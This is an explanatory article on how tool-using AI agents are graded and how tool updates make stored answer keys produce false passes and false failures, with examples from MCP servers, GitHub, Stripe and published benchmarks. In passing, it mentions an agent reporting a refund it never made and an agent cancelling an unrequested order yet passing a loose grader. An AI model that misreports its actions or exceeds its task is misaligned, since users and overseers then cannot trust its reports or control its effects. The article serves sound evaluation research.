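# Grading AI agents when their tools change: from matching tool calls to checking information

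## How agents that use tools are graded

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling software tools and reading what they return. For example, a support agent looks up an order and refunds it, and a coding agent edits a file and runs the tests. People who build or buy agents usually measure how often they get the work right by running them on tasks whose correct solutions were written in advance. A solution can be an answer, a change to a database or a sequence of actions, and researchers have built graders that check each of these. Many early graders relied on the sequence of actions, which becomes outdated when a company changes the software behind the tools.

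Suppose a user asks an agent whether to take a coat in New York. The agent has a tool, which is a software function with a name, parameters and a returned result. In a sample from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tool is named `get_weather` and its only parameter is `location`. The model writes a structured request to call `get_weather` with `location` set to "New York". The program that hosts the model passes the request to a weather service, normally through an API (the interface by which one program calls another), and gives the model the result, which is 72°F and partly cloudy. The model then tells the user to leave the coat at home. The trajectory of the run is the ordered record of the question, the call, the result and the reply.

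The model uses a short description of the tool and a schema, which formally describes what goes in and what comes out, but never the code inside the tool. The schema for `get_weather` requires a location in the form of text. A fuller version of the sample tool also has a schema for its result, with a number for the temperature in Celsius, text for the conditions and a number for the humidity. These schemas constrain only the form of the data, so if the service returned yesterday's temperature by mistake, the result would still fit. Programmers also use "schema" for the description of the fields in a database, such as the customer number attached to each order.

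Until recently, developers had to write a separate connection for every service they wanted a model to reach. In November 2024, Anthropic published a common standard for these connections, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), with the stated aim of ending this custom work (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). An MCP server offers tools in a standard format that any compliant agent can use. Its developers count close to half a billion downloads a month for the protocol's main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An agent requests the list of tools from the server, and the specification allows that list to change over time. The agent therefore works with the server's current tools, even when the stored answer key was written for an earlier list.

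Tool calls can also fail, and the trajectory includes the failed calls. A call to a tool that does not exist returns an "unknown tool" error. A call with a bad value, such as a departure date in the past, returns a message that the model can act on, so many good runs contain a wrong call followed by a right one. The grader has to decide whether the wrong call counts.

### What a grader can look at

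A grader can see from the calls which tools the agent chose, what values it passed and in what order. This can reveal that the agent invented a tool, entered a city in a date field or issued a refund it had no authority to give. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), treats such checks as diagnostic, measuring local competence in invoking tools rather than completion of the task. The calls alone do not show what the tools returned, so a grader could miss that an agent sent a correct request, received an empty list and carried on without addressing it. The grader also cannot tell whether an unfamiliar series of calls is a mistake or another way to get the same data.

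A grader can check what information an agent obtained by reading the tool results. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) grade agents this way in *The World Won't Stay Still*. Their framework, ProEvolve, generates successive versions of an online shop and an airline booking system, and records the smallest set of facts that each stage of a task requires. The grader then checks whether the agent obtained and used those facts. Any tool may supply a fact, so two agents that took different routes can earn the same mark, and the grader can distinguish an answer based on retrieved data from a lucky guess. An agent may fetch every price and still name the wrong product, so the grader has to check how the agent used the facts as well as whether it obtained them. The agent may also cancel an order along the way, which a list of required facts would not reveal.

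The final state is whatever the database or files contain when the run ends. A grader compares it with the intended contents and ignores how the agent got there. This suits tasks that change something. If the job is to fill a shopping basket, it matters little whether the agent adds the goods one by one or all at once, as long as they are the right ones. Hu and colleagues list τ-bench, in which agents deal with simulated users under company rules, among the benchmarks that judge the final state. But many tasks change nothing. After the question about the coat, every database looks the same whether the agent answered well, answered badly or never called a tool. The final state also leaves out what the agent told the user, and it may not show a change that the agent made and then reversed.

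The final answer is the part the user sees, and when it is short and factual, comparing it with a stored answer is often enough. Longer replies are harder to grade. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of tool use in dialogue, scored replies with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a reply shares with a reference text. A reply can share nearly all of that wording and still give a wrong price. The final answer also doesn't show how the agent reached it. An agent that picks at random between two products will be right half the time, and an agent can report a refund it never made.

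### Why early benchmarks compared calls

Call matching compares the agent's tool calls with a stored list of correct ones, called the reference trajectory. Several benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 used some form of it, for reasons that were sound at the time.

One reason was that running the agent's code did not show whether it was right. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Gorilla*, collected 1,645 API calls from three public libraries of machine-learning models and asked language models to write the right call for a request in plain English. Programs are usually checked by running them on test cases, but more than 40 models in the collection could classify an image, so a test confirming that an image had been classified could not show whether the chosen model matched the reference. They therefore compared the calls themselves. Their grader parses each call into a syntax tree, a diagram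 of its parts (the function, the arguments, the values), and checks whether the parts that matter match the reference. For a request that calls for a particular image model, it checks the loading function, the library and the model's name, but ignores an optional setting. It also ignores differences in layout. Each task needed exactly one call, so the grader did not have to consider the order of calls or alternative chains of calls.

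The same Berkeley project later produced the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL. In its syntax-tree test, as *APIGen* (2024) describes it, the grader checks the function's name, the required parameters and the types of the values. A separate test runs the calls. In *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), IBM's researchers evaluated their own model and found the части of this second test that used web services markedly brittle, because services were unavailable or limited the number of calls. The syntax-tree test avoids these problems because it doesn't run the calls. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, add that syntax-tree matching scales easily to thousands of functions, and describe the leaderboard as the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. By then the leaderboard also included tasks with several steps and a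 changing state.

Cost also favoured grading against reference calls. Writing them is expensive, but a benchmark's builders pay for it once, and a machine can then compare each new model's calls with them. For API-Bank, Li and colleagues had two annotators discuss each dialogue and two more check it, at an average of $8 per dialogue. They annotated 400 dialogues, discarded 21.5 per cent and kept 314, which contained 753 calls. They also froze the results of outside searches so that each query returned the same results in every run. They counted two calls as matching if they performed the same database queries or changes and returned the same results, even if their text differed. But the benchmark still graded each predicted call against the annotators' calls.

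The main alternative was a judge, human or artificial. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) worked with 16,464 real web APIs, whose behaviour shifted over time, and with tasks that had any number of valid solutions. They called it "infeasible" to annotate one fixed path per task, so they gave ChatGPT written criteria, had it judge each run several times and averaged the results. It agreed with human annotators on 80.3 per cent of decisions about which of two solutions was better, and on 87.1 per cent of decisions about whether a run had passed. Roughly one pass verdict in eight therefore differed from the human one. That is a lot of noise to accept in exchange for flexibility on a leaderboard that ranks models a few points apart, whereas a syntax-tree comparison returns the same verdict every time. A judging model can also produce output that the software cannot read. *Notation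 Matters* (2026), which compared data formats across four benchmarks, reports that this happened in about 3.6 per cent of trials on one of them.

Call matching was easy to repeat and needed no judge, but it depended on the tools staying as they were when the annotators wrote the answer key. They do stay the same in a self-contained test, where the builders give the model a fixed set of functions along with the question. They may not when an agent works on software still under development. Li and colleagues built ProEvolve for that case, and they describe exact matching of tool sequences as brittle once names, schemas and routes to the data change between versions.

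### A shopping question in four versions

In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's agent, "What was the cheapest item I bought in March?" The customer placed two orders that month, one for a kettle at $40 (list price $50) and one for a lamp at $25 (list price $60). The customer means the price paid, so the correct answer is the lamp.

In version A of the shop's software the agent has three tools, and the reference trajectory consists of four calls.

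| Call in version A | Result |
|---|---|
| `find_user` with the customer's email address | the customer number |
| `list_orders` with the customer number and `month` set to March | two order numbers |
| `get_order_items` with the first order number | kettle, $40 |
| `get_order_items` with the second order number | lamp, $25 |

None of these calls changes anything in the shop's database. Every call after the first depends on an earlier result, because the agent cannot list the orders without the customer number, or open an order without its order number. The agent could make the two calls to `get_order_items` in either sequence.

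Versions B, C and D each start from version A and alter it in a different way.

In version B, the developers replace all three tools with one, `get_purchase_history`, which takes the customer's email address and a month and returns every item bought, with the price paid. The agent can now get in one call the information that used to take four. ProEvolve includes a similar change, adding a purchase-history tool that gets from a customer's identity to the products they bought in fewer steps, although there the older tools need not be removed at the same time.

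Version C is a smaller edit that renames the `month` parameter of `list_orders` to `period`. The data stay where they were and the agent still needs four calls, but a request that uses `month` no longer fits the schema. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier benchmark, ToolQA-D, tests agents on changes of this type. GPT-4 rewrote the names, parameters and response formats of its tools.

In version D, `get_order_items` keeps its name, parameters and schema, but it now returns the list price. The price paid has moved to a new tool, `get_invoice`, which takes an order number. Under MCP, adding `get_invoice` could trigger a notice that the list of tools has changed, but the notice contains no details, and `get_order_items` looks the same in the refreshed list. Calls to `get_order_items` still succeed, and both $50 and $40 are valid values under its schema. An agent that reads only the list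 prices will find the kettle cheaper than the lamp. ProEvolve does not yet generate such changes, though Li and colleagues plan to add drift in tool behaviour.

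## Finding out what a software change does to the answer key

Versions B, C and D of the shop are fictional, but developers of real tools often make similar changes. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,869 MCP servers from Smithery, a hosting site, every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7 per cent in the first week to 52.0 per cent in the twelfth. They attribute the decline mainly to updates that left servers incompatible with other software, but their evidence is two general error messages, "bad request" and "internal server error", which can have other causes. The figures are better evidence that a live server may no longer work when someone wants to repeat a test than that its developers redesigned the tools.

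The histories of published packages are more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers, about 18 per server. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1 per cent. So 54.6 per cent of the tools that an answer key written for the first version could mention had been modified or deprecated.

Many of these changes leave the old calls working. The six commonest patterns were the same on Smithery and in the package histories:

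- a reworded tool description
- a new tool
- a reworded parameter description
- a new optional parameter
- the replacement of a tool
- a reworded tool description together with a new optional parameter

Only replacing a tool is likely to make an old call invalid. *SchemaCaps* (2026), a study of successive server releases, classes a change to a tool's inputs as compatible if every old call stays valid, so adding an optional parameter is compatible but renaming a parameter is not. A valid call can still be the wrong answer, because the tool may now do something else or the agent may have a better way to do the task.

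### What the change does to the agent

After an update, an agent's score can fall because the agent does worse or because the answer key is out of date. Liu and colleagues' main experiment measures how much worse the agents do, since its scoring doesn't use a stored list of calls that could go out of date. A language model, DeepSeek-Chat, read each task, the agent's run and its final answer, and scored from 1 to 10 how well the agent had fulfilled the task.

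The experiment used 123 servers with 1,272 tools. DeepSeek-Chat also wrote the tasks, and 201 passed checks for solvability and usefulness. On average, the agent had 26 tools available for a task and needed about four calls. Liu and colleagues wanted to run the tasks on several versions of each server, but real old versions often no longer work because the software they depend on has changed. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the servers' code. In each round, it chose one of 11 "mutation operators", each an instruction for making one type of change.

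Four of the operators work on whole tools: they add a tool, replace one with a version that covers its main uses, remove one and move its functions into another, or add one and reword the descriptions of related tools. Another four work on parameters: they add optional ones, alter the permitted values or types, drop redundant ones, or add and remove parameters while updating the tool's description. The last three reword the description of a tool, of its parameters, or of both. Liu and colleagues told the model to preserve what each server could do, so their benchmark largely omits two changes that matter a great deal to an answer key: the loss of data a task needs, and a change in what an existing call means.

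They tested 12 models on the original servers and on versions that had gone through three and five rounds of changes. The table gives the average score for task fulfilment and the overall change as a percentage of the original score.

| Model | Original | Three rounds | Five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
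| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.40 | 6.13 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.23 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.46 | 4.55 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
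| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

Nine of the 12 models did worse after five rounds. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost about one point out of ten, but this doesn't mean they failed 14 per cent more tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 started level with them and lost much less. A Claude model wrote the changes, which might have favoured Claude agents, but Sonnet 4.6 declined as much as GPT-5.4. The two weakest models' scores barely changed, probably because they were already failing most of the tasks.

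For the three strongest models, planning errors and errors in interpreting results each rose by about a third. Invalid calls and poor choices of tool did not increase significantly, so the agents mostly coped with the new schemas. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find train tickets from Hangzhou to Beijing using a tool that had gained optional filters for minimum and maximum price. The agent set both to zero and found no trains, and its score fell from 10 to 4. A grader should count that failure against the agent, because the tool could still return every train.

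The operators that added tools lowered the score the most, by 0.96 and 0.90 points, followed by the one that reworded a tool's description, by 0.81. Replacing a tool raised the score by 0.10, and removing one lowered it by 0.13. These estimates are rough, because Liu and colleagues divided each loss equally among the operators that had affected a server.

Liu and colleagues also checked the judge and the simulated changes. Three human experts ranked each task's runs across the three stages, and DeepSeek-Chat's rankings correlated with theirs at between 0.73 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. That supports the direction of the results more than the exact size of the drops. To check the simulated changes, they ran 86 tasks on 50 real past versions that still worked. GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 on the past versions and 7.56 on the current ones, and the two Claude 4.6 models also did worse on the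 past versions. Liu and colleagues read this as confirmation that real changes cause the same trouble, but in the simulation agents did worse on the newer software. A likely explanation is that the tasks suited the version they came from and agents do worse on any other version.

### What the change does to the key

A grader that compares tool calls with an outdated answer key can mark a correct run wrong (a false failure) or a wrong run correct (a false pass). A software change can also make the task unsolvable, so that agents can no longer carry out the stored solution.

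Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, give an example of the same action requiring different tool calls. Their agents do household chores in a text game. In the original version, an agent walks to a drawer by calling `Go` with `receptacle` set to "drawer 1". In a version with new names, it calls `NavigateTo` with `destination` set to the same drawer. A further version merges 13 tools into five, and the agent calls `ReceptacleControl` with `action` set to "navigate_to" and `target` set to the drawer. All three calls take the agent to the same drawer, but an answer key that contains the original call matches only the first.

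The next table applies six types of change to the shop and the question about the cheapest item bought in March. It assumes that the grader still has the four calls of version A.

| Change | Example in the shop | Result with the old key |
|---|---|---|
| Rename | `month` becomes `period` (version C) | False failure for an agent that uses the new name |
| Parameter change | `list_orders` now also requires a year | False failure, because the correct call has a value that the key lacks |
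| Merger | `get_purchase_history` replaces all three tools (version B) | False failure for every correct run |
| Shortcut | The shop adds `get_purchase_history` and keeps the old tools | False failure for an agent that takes the short route |
| Removal | The shop withdraws `list_orders` | Unsolvable task if no other tool has the data; otherwise false failure |
| Changed meaning, same schema | `get_order_items` returns the list price (version D) | False pass for an agent that repeats the old calls; false failure for one that uses `get_invoice` |

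A rename can also cause a false pass if the grader never runs the calls. An agent may use the old name because it learned it in training or because its instructions are out of date. The live server rejects the call, but the grader passes it because it matches the key. *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, reports results on ToolQA-D, a benchmark from 2024. On easy questions, a small Llama model trained on the old tools fell from 70.2 to 37.2 per cent when the server had changed but the prompt still described the old tools.

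On 14 October, GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, merged several of its MCP server's tools for handling pull requests, which are proposed changes to code (GitHub, 2025). Two weeks later, it merged `get_issue`, `get_issue_comments` and two other tools into `issue_read`, whose `method` parameter selects the operation (GitHub, 2025). Grading with a September answer key that listed `get_issue` would fail every agent that correctly read an issue in November. Old and new operations don't always match one to one, since four tools for reviewing pull requests became one tool with three methods.

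GitHub also removed some tools from the server's default configuration. They still exist, but an agent using the default settings cannot see them, so it cannot complete a task that depends on one until someone changes the settings. A grader using the old answer key would mark the agent down even if it correctly reported the problem.

Shortcuts are easier to miss because the old calls still work. In January, GitHub (2026) changed the tools that assign work to its Copilot coding agent so that they immediately return a job number or a link to the pull request. Suppose an answer key lists an assignment followed by a search for the pull request. An agent that uses the link doesn't need to search, but the grader would penalise it for skipping that step.

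### Stripe: new names for the same request

Stripe, a payments company, changed one request three times in about two months. A business can use this request to set how many days Stripe holds the money from a sale before paying it out. Suppose the task is to set the delay to seven days, and the answer key has the value 7 under `settlement_timing.delay_days`.

Stripe announced the first change on 30 July in *Renames the parameter for custom settlement timing on the Balance Settings API* (2025). The parameter became `delay_days_override`, to distinguish a delay the business requests from Stripe's default. In August, Stripe published *Nests the Balance Settings request object under a new Payments parameter* (2025), which moved the settings inside a new `payments` parameter. The 7 now belonged in `payments.settlement_timing.delay_days_override`. In September, Stripe made the payment settings optional,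 so that a business could update other settings without including them.

The first two changes broke the old call without changing what the business was asking for. A grader using the July key would therefore fail a correct agent in September. Stripe applies such changes only when a customer moves to a newer version of its API, so the key stays accurate until the tester upgrades.

Stripe sometimes replaces a whole endpoint, the address a program sends requests to. In March 2025 it replaced its methods for looking up a customer's upcoming invoice with one that creates a preview invoice. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) examined this change among others. The paper defines interface drift as changes to the tools' descriptions, parameters or list that don't affect how the tools behave.

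Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, a benchmark of conversations among several people, and 200 from the Berkeley leaderboard. The model attempted each task with the original tools and again with tools altered by out-of-date examples in the descriptions, renamed or reordered parameters, or distractors, which are extra tools with similar descriptions. Before scoring the second attempt, they rewrote the correct call with the new names. This kept the answer key up to date, so a lower score meant that the model had done worse.

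With all the alterations applied, the model failed 22 DICE-BENCH tasks and 45 Berkeley tasks that it had previously solved. Its accuracy with the altered tools was 71.7 per cent on DICE-BENCH and 58.0 per cent on Berkeley. The study mainly aimed to repair such failures while the agent runs. A program checked each call against the schema, showed the model any errors and let it try again, which raised accuracy to 81.3 and 80.5 per cent respectively. Asking the model again without showing it the errors helped little.

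The more useful result for grading comes from testing each alteration separately on the DICE-BENCH tasks. A distractor lowered accuracy from 75.7 to 71.0 per cent, and outdated examples lowered it from 76.0 to 74.7. Changing the parameters' names and order lowered it only from 76.7 to 76.0. The model used the new names in its calls, so if Chattopadhyay and colleagues had kept the old answer key, the grader would have rejected every correct call that contained a renamed parameter. The model would then have looked far more fragile than it was.

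Both studies found that adding tools lowered agents' performance more than most other changes did, even though every call in the old answer key stays valid. Renaming a parameter or replacing a tool lowered performance only a little, but it makes the old key wrong. The drop in a call-matching score after an update is therefore a poor measure of how much worse the agent has become.

Even an up-to-date key produced false failures. Chattopadhyay and colleagues read 13 calls by three other models that still counted as wrong after the repair. Eleven were correct but had a value in a different format or wording, such as "AI" where the key had "artificial intelligence". These failures come from the scoring rule and would occur even if the tools never changed.

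The researchers invented the alterations, so they compared them with 11 real entries in the change logs of Stripe and Notion. Six entries matched the altered descriptions and parameters, and three resembled the extra tools. The other two were larger redesigns that the experiment did not cover. Eleven entries are too few to show how common each type of change is. The experiment also provides little evidence about the strongest models. On the Berkeley tasks, the score of GPT-4o-mini, an old model, fell only from 86.5 to 84.0 per cent.

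### GitHub: the same call with the opposite effect

The GitHub server's `create_repository` tool creates a repository, which stores a project's code and history. The tool requires a name and accepts an optional `private` parameter. A call with only a name creates a public repository in version 1.3 but a private one in version 1.4, from June 2026.

In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) confirmed this by running both versions and recording the requests that the server would have sent to GitHub. Setting `private` to true gave a private repository in both versions. They are concerned about the security risk that an agent may prepare a call for version 1.4 and have it approved, but a server still running version 1.3 may carry it out and publish code that the user meant to keep private.

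The change also makes an answer key wrong, in a way that depends on the task. Suppose the task is to create a public repository named "project-x", and the key, written for version 1.3, contains only the name. On version 1.4, an agent that supplies only the name creates a private repository but still passes. An agent that also sets `private` to false creates the public repository the user wanted, but a strict comparison fails it because of the extra value.

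Now suppose the user wants a private repository, so the key has `private` set to true. That call still works in version 1.4, but so does a call with only the name. A strict grader would fail the shorter call, even though it also creates a private repository.

Microsoft made a similar change to its server for Azure, its cloud service. Kim and Kang found that a call that didn't mention network access produced a request with public access on in one test release and off in the next. They confirmed the difference with 30 pairs of calls. If an agent's task were to create a publicly accessible resource, the old call would now be a false pass.

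A tester could spot both changes by comparing the tools' descriptions. In GitHub's documentation for version 1.4, the `private` parameter "Defaults to true (private) when omitted". Azure's new release added a parameter for network access. An automatic test that checks only whether the old calls are still valid would miss both changes.

Kim and Kang also found changes that comparing descriptions could not reveal. Two releases of a reference server for Git, the program that tracks changes to code, gave agents the same relevant description. The older release misread one value as a command option and created a file, while the newer one rejected the call. In version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a server for databases, a call could alter data even in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 blocked the same call in all five trials. Both updates fixed faults, so an answer key recorded before the fix could contain a call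 that the server now rejects. A grader that never runs the calls would still accept it.

To find such changes, a tester has to run the stored calls on both versions in a test environment and compare the results and effects. This would have exposed all four of Kim and Kang's cases if the stored calls included the ones whose behaviour changed. The comparison would not reveal a shortcut, because the old calls would return what they did before, so the tester also has to look at what the new tools can do.

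## Deciding whether call matching can be repaired

A tester who knows which calls an update broke can loosen the comparison or change the answer key. Both remove some false failures, but a repair must also keep wrong runs from passing. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) applies that standard to existing graders by comparing each grader's verdict with that of an expert who has read the run.

### The matching rules

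Suppose the reference trajectory has m calls, r₁ to rₘ, and the agent made n calls, p₁ to pₙ. The grader first needs a test for whether two calls match. The loosest common test requires only that the tools have the same name. Strict argument matching also requires the same parameters with the same values. Partial argument matching requires every value in the reference call to appear in the agent's call, but lets the agent add others. *RC-GRPO* (2026), a method for training agents, uses partial matching so that an agent can set an optional parameter without losing its reward.

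The grader then pairs the agent's calls with the reference calls, using each call at most once. If k is the largest number of matching pairs it can form, the usual rules are as follows.

| Rule | Definition |
|---|---|
| Exact sequence | n = m, and pᵢ matches rᵢ for every i |
| Same order, extra calls allowed | r₁ to rₘ all have matches among the agent's calls, in that order |
| Any order, extra calls allowed | k = m |
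| Recall | k / m, the share of reference calls that the agent made |
| Precision | k / n, the share of the agent's calls that are in the reference |
| F1 | 2k / (m + n), which combines recall and precision |

Pairing calls can also cause errors. Suppose the key has two calls to `list_orders`, one with only a customer number and one that also sets `month` to March. The agent makes both calls, March first. Under partial matching, a grader that takes the first available match may pair the agent's March call with the reference call that has no month. The agent's remaining call has no month, so it can't match the March reference call, and a correct run gets half marks. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *AuditKIT* by searching for the pairing with the most matches. They found first-match pairing in the code of three other graders, including the Berkeley leaderboard's.

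Settings with similar names can also follow different rules. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has an "any order" setting that allows extra calls, according to ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, and Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines its any-order metric the same way. The "unordered" setting in LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* requires the same calls as the reference, and a separate "superset" setting allows extras. ADK requires the exact sequence by default.

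The choice of matching rule can change a score substantially. *EO-Gym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse satellite images, applies several rules to the same runs. The best-performing model used exactly the reference sequence of tools in 59.3 per cent of runs, and all the reference tools in any order in 76.0 per cent.

*BADGER* (Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the data company Merkle uses to test agents that answer questions from business databases. Each test question has a stored list of expected tools. Tool Recall is 1 if the agent calls every tool on the list and 0 otherwise. Tool Order is 1 if the agent calls the tools in the listed order, with extra calls allowed. The Excess score is 1 minus the share of the agent's calls that can't be paired one-to-one with tools on the list. Serrao and colleagues added it after seeing agents repeat a retrieval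 with identical inputs.

All three scores use only the tools' names. Tool Recall also doesn't depend on how often a tool appears, so an agent that opened only one of the shop customer's two orders would still get full marks. It would lose marks on Tool Order, because the list contains `get_order_items` twice.

BADGER allows for different names when it grades database queries, but not when it scores tool use. For queries, a language model matches the columns in two result tables, even if their names differ, and a program then compares the contents. This metric agreed well with human experts on 150 queries from client work, but that comparison did not cover the tool scores.

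*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 1,228 tools and 5,670 requests. Its Exact Match score checks whether the agent chose exactly the reference tools, by name. Inclusion is the share of the reference tools that the agent chose, and Usage compares the parameters. A language model also checks the final answer against a stored one.

The scores for calls and answers can differ greatly. On indirectly worded requests, GPT-5-mini chose exactly the reference tools 15.5 per cent of the time but answered correctly 38.0 per cent of the time, so at least 22.5 per cent of its runs gave an accepted answer despite failing the exact match. Some of these may be false failures, but the model may also have known the answer already or made an unnecessary call. On tasks where each call depended on the one before, Qwen3-235B matched the tools in 82.4 per cent of runs and answered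 correctly in 79.1 per cent, so at least 3.3 per cent of its runs used all the right tools but ended in a wrong answer.

He and colleagues removed tools that duplicated the function of others, so that each task would have a predictable set of correct tools. This makes call matching fairer when the benchmark is released, but it doesn't protect against a later update that adds a shortcut.

### Scoring the shopping question

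The customer wants to know which item they bought in March was the cheapest, and the key still lists the four calls from version A. The table applies the rules with strict argument matching. In version D, the correct agent opens both orders to see what the customer bought, then both invoices to see the prices paid.

| Run | Exact sequence | Same order, extras allowed | Any order, extras allowed | Recall | Precision |
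|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct, opens the lamp order first | Fail | Fail | Pass | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| B, correct, calls `get_purchase_history` | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0/4 | 0/1 |
| C, correct, uses `period` | Fail | Fail | Fail | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| D, correct, also opens the invoices | Fail | Pass | Pass | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| D, wrong, repeats the old calls | Pass | Pass | Pass | 4/4 | 4/4 |

If the grader ignores the sequence of calls, it no longer penalises the agent for opening the lamp order first. UiPath's *Tool Call Args Evaluator*, another tool for testing agents, would still penalise that agent, because it compares the first stored call to a tool with the agent's first call to the same tool, the second with the second, and so on. It would compare the lamp's order number with the kettle's both times, so neither call would match.

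In version C, matching by name alone raises the score from 3 of 4 to 4 of 4. Partial argument matching doesn't help, because the key requires a value for `month` and the agent's call has no such parameter. If a different agent tries `month`, gets an error and then uses `period`, its failed call matches the key, so its recall is 4 of 4 and it passes both rules that allow extra calls. A grader that checks only the requests therefore scores this agent higher than the one that read the schema.

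No rule rescues version B. The only tool the agent called isn't in the key, so there is nothing to pair, even by name.

In version D, allowing extra calls lets the correct agent pass. But the agent that repeats the old calls also passes, even though it wrongly tells the customer that the kettle was cheapest. This wrong run also scores higher than the correct one on both precision (1 against 0.67) and F1 (1 against 0.8). Any rule that compares only calls and accepts the reference trajectory must accept the wrong run, because the calls are identical. A grader can catch the error only by looking at what the tools returned or what the agent told the customer.

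Looser rules also accept mistakes that a strict rule would reject. An agent can pass name-only matching by opening the kettle order twice, without ever seeing the lamp. If extra calls are allowed, it can also pass after answering the question correctly and then canceling an order. LangChain's "subset" setting rejects any call outside the reference, including that cancellation, but it would also reject the shortcut in version B.

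### When the agent can no longer reach the reference

These rules still depend on the agent being able to make the reference calls. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single mistake may make those calls impossible, even if the tools never change.

Agents had to make chains of up to eight tool calls. Each tool took a whole number and used a hidden formula to produce another. For example, a tool might multiply the number by 7, add 3 and keep the last five digits. The agent had to copy the result into its next call and choose the next tool based on whether the result was odd or even. If it chose the wrong tool, it got a different number from the one in the reference and continued from that number.

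Noorain and colleagues tested each step both with a correct history up to that point and with the model's own earlier calls, including any mistakes. On chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B was right 57.2 per cent of the time with a correct history and 17.9 per cent with its own, so its earlier mistakes reduced its accuracy by about 69 per cent.

The researchers wanted to know how much harm a mistake did and how often an agent got back on track. They defined the harm, or severity, as

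severity = 1 − (accuracy after an earlier mistake ÷ accuracy with no earlier mistake).

A severity of 0 means that later calls are as accurate as ever, and 1 means that they are all wrong. Recovery is how often an agent that has gone wrong returns to the correct path at the next step.

None of the 869 calls that followed a mistake was correct when measured against the fixed reference, so severity was exactly 1. The agent had another step to recover in 580 of those cases but never did.

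These zeros come from the scoring rule. Suppose the reference number at the third step is 41306, but the agent chose the wrong tool at the second step and has 88120. Even if it then chooses the right tool for 88120 and copies the number correctly, the grader will accept only 41306. The agent can't work out that number because it doesn't know the formulas, and it would guess it about once in 100,000 tries, or an expected 0.0058 times in 580 attempts. An agent that recovered from a wrong choice a fifth of the time would therefore get the same score as one that never did.

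Fitting a statistical model can obscure the problem. When Noorain and colleagues fitted one to these results, it estimated severities of 0.92 and 0.73 for a quantity that was exactly 1, and the standard checks on the fit showed nothing wrong.

How far this applies outside their test depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. In the shop, an agent that mistypes the customer's email address can search again with the right one and then make all the reference calls. Noorain and colleagues argue that the fault affects any fixed reference whose values the agent cannot reconstruct, but they have not yet tested this on an established benchmark such as the Berkeley leaderboard.

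Ordinary software produces values that change from run to run. Suppose the customer asks the agent to return the lamp and email the return number. The shop creates a new number each time, so the number in the answer key is wrong for every later run. An agent could do everything right and still fail strict matching on the email.

Noorain and colleagues remedy this by scoring each call from the state the agent is actually in. If the agent has 88120, the right call is the one that correctly continues from 88120. In the shop, the grader would check that the email contains the return number that the agent received. The researchers had saved every response, so they could rescore the runs without calling the models again. Calls with no earlier mistake got the same scores under both rules, as they should.

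| Model | Severity against the fixed reference | Severity from the agent's own state | 89% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.149 | 0.021 to 0.268 |
| ALLaM 2 7B | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.066 to 0.503 |

The two models were about 15 and 32 per cent less accurate after a mistake than before it, and most of the apparent damage disappeared. However, the intervals are wide, and the lower end of each is close to zero. Both are small models with open weights. Three larger open models made too few mistakes for a useful estimate, including one that made none in 298 steps. The task was also easy in one respect, since a correct argument was just a number copied from the previous result. The severities are therefore weak evidence about today's strongest agents, but the fault in the scoring does not depend on how good the model is.

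Noorain and colleagues list the drawbacks of their remedy. A call no longer has one right answer, the grader takes more work to build, and scores are harder to compare between systems. A high score also no longer implies that the agent completed the task, since an agent can start from a wrong number, take every later step correctly, and still reach a wrong answer. The researchers therefore kept the fixed-reference score as their main result and reported the new score beside it.

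Scoring from the agent's state also requires a rule for the agent's next step in every state. For the number chains, one sentence about odd and even numbers is enough. For the shop, someone would have to write rules for using customer numbers, order numbers and invoices, and revise them when the tools change. In version D, an agent that copies each order number correctly into `get_order_items` would still pass, unless the rules included the tool's new meaning.

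### Accepting other tools and routes

Another repair is to add more correct solutions to the answer key. *DynSTEER* (2026) points out that graders still rely mostly on a single reference path, although a task may have several correct ones. The simplest extension is to list interchangeable tools and have the grader accept any of them.

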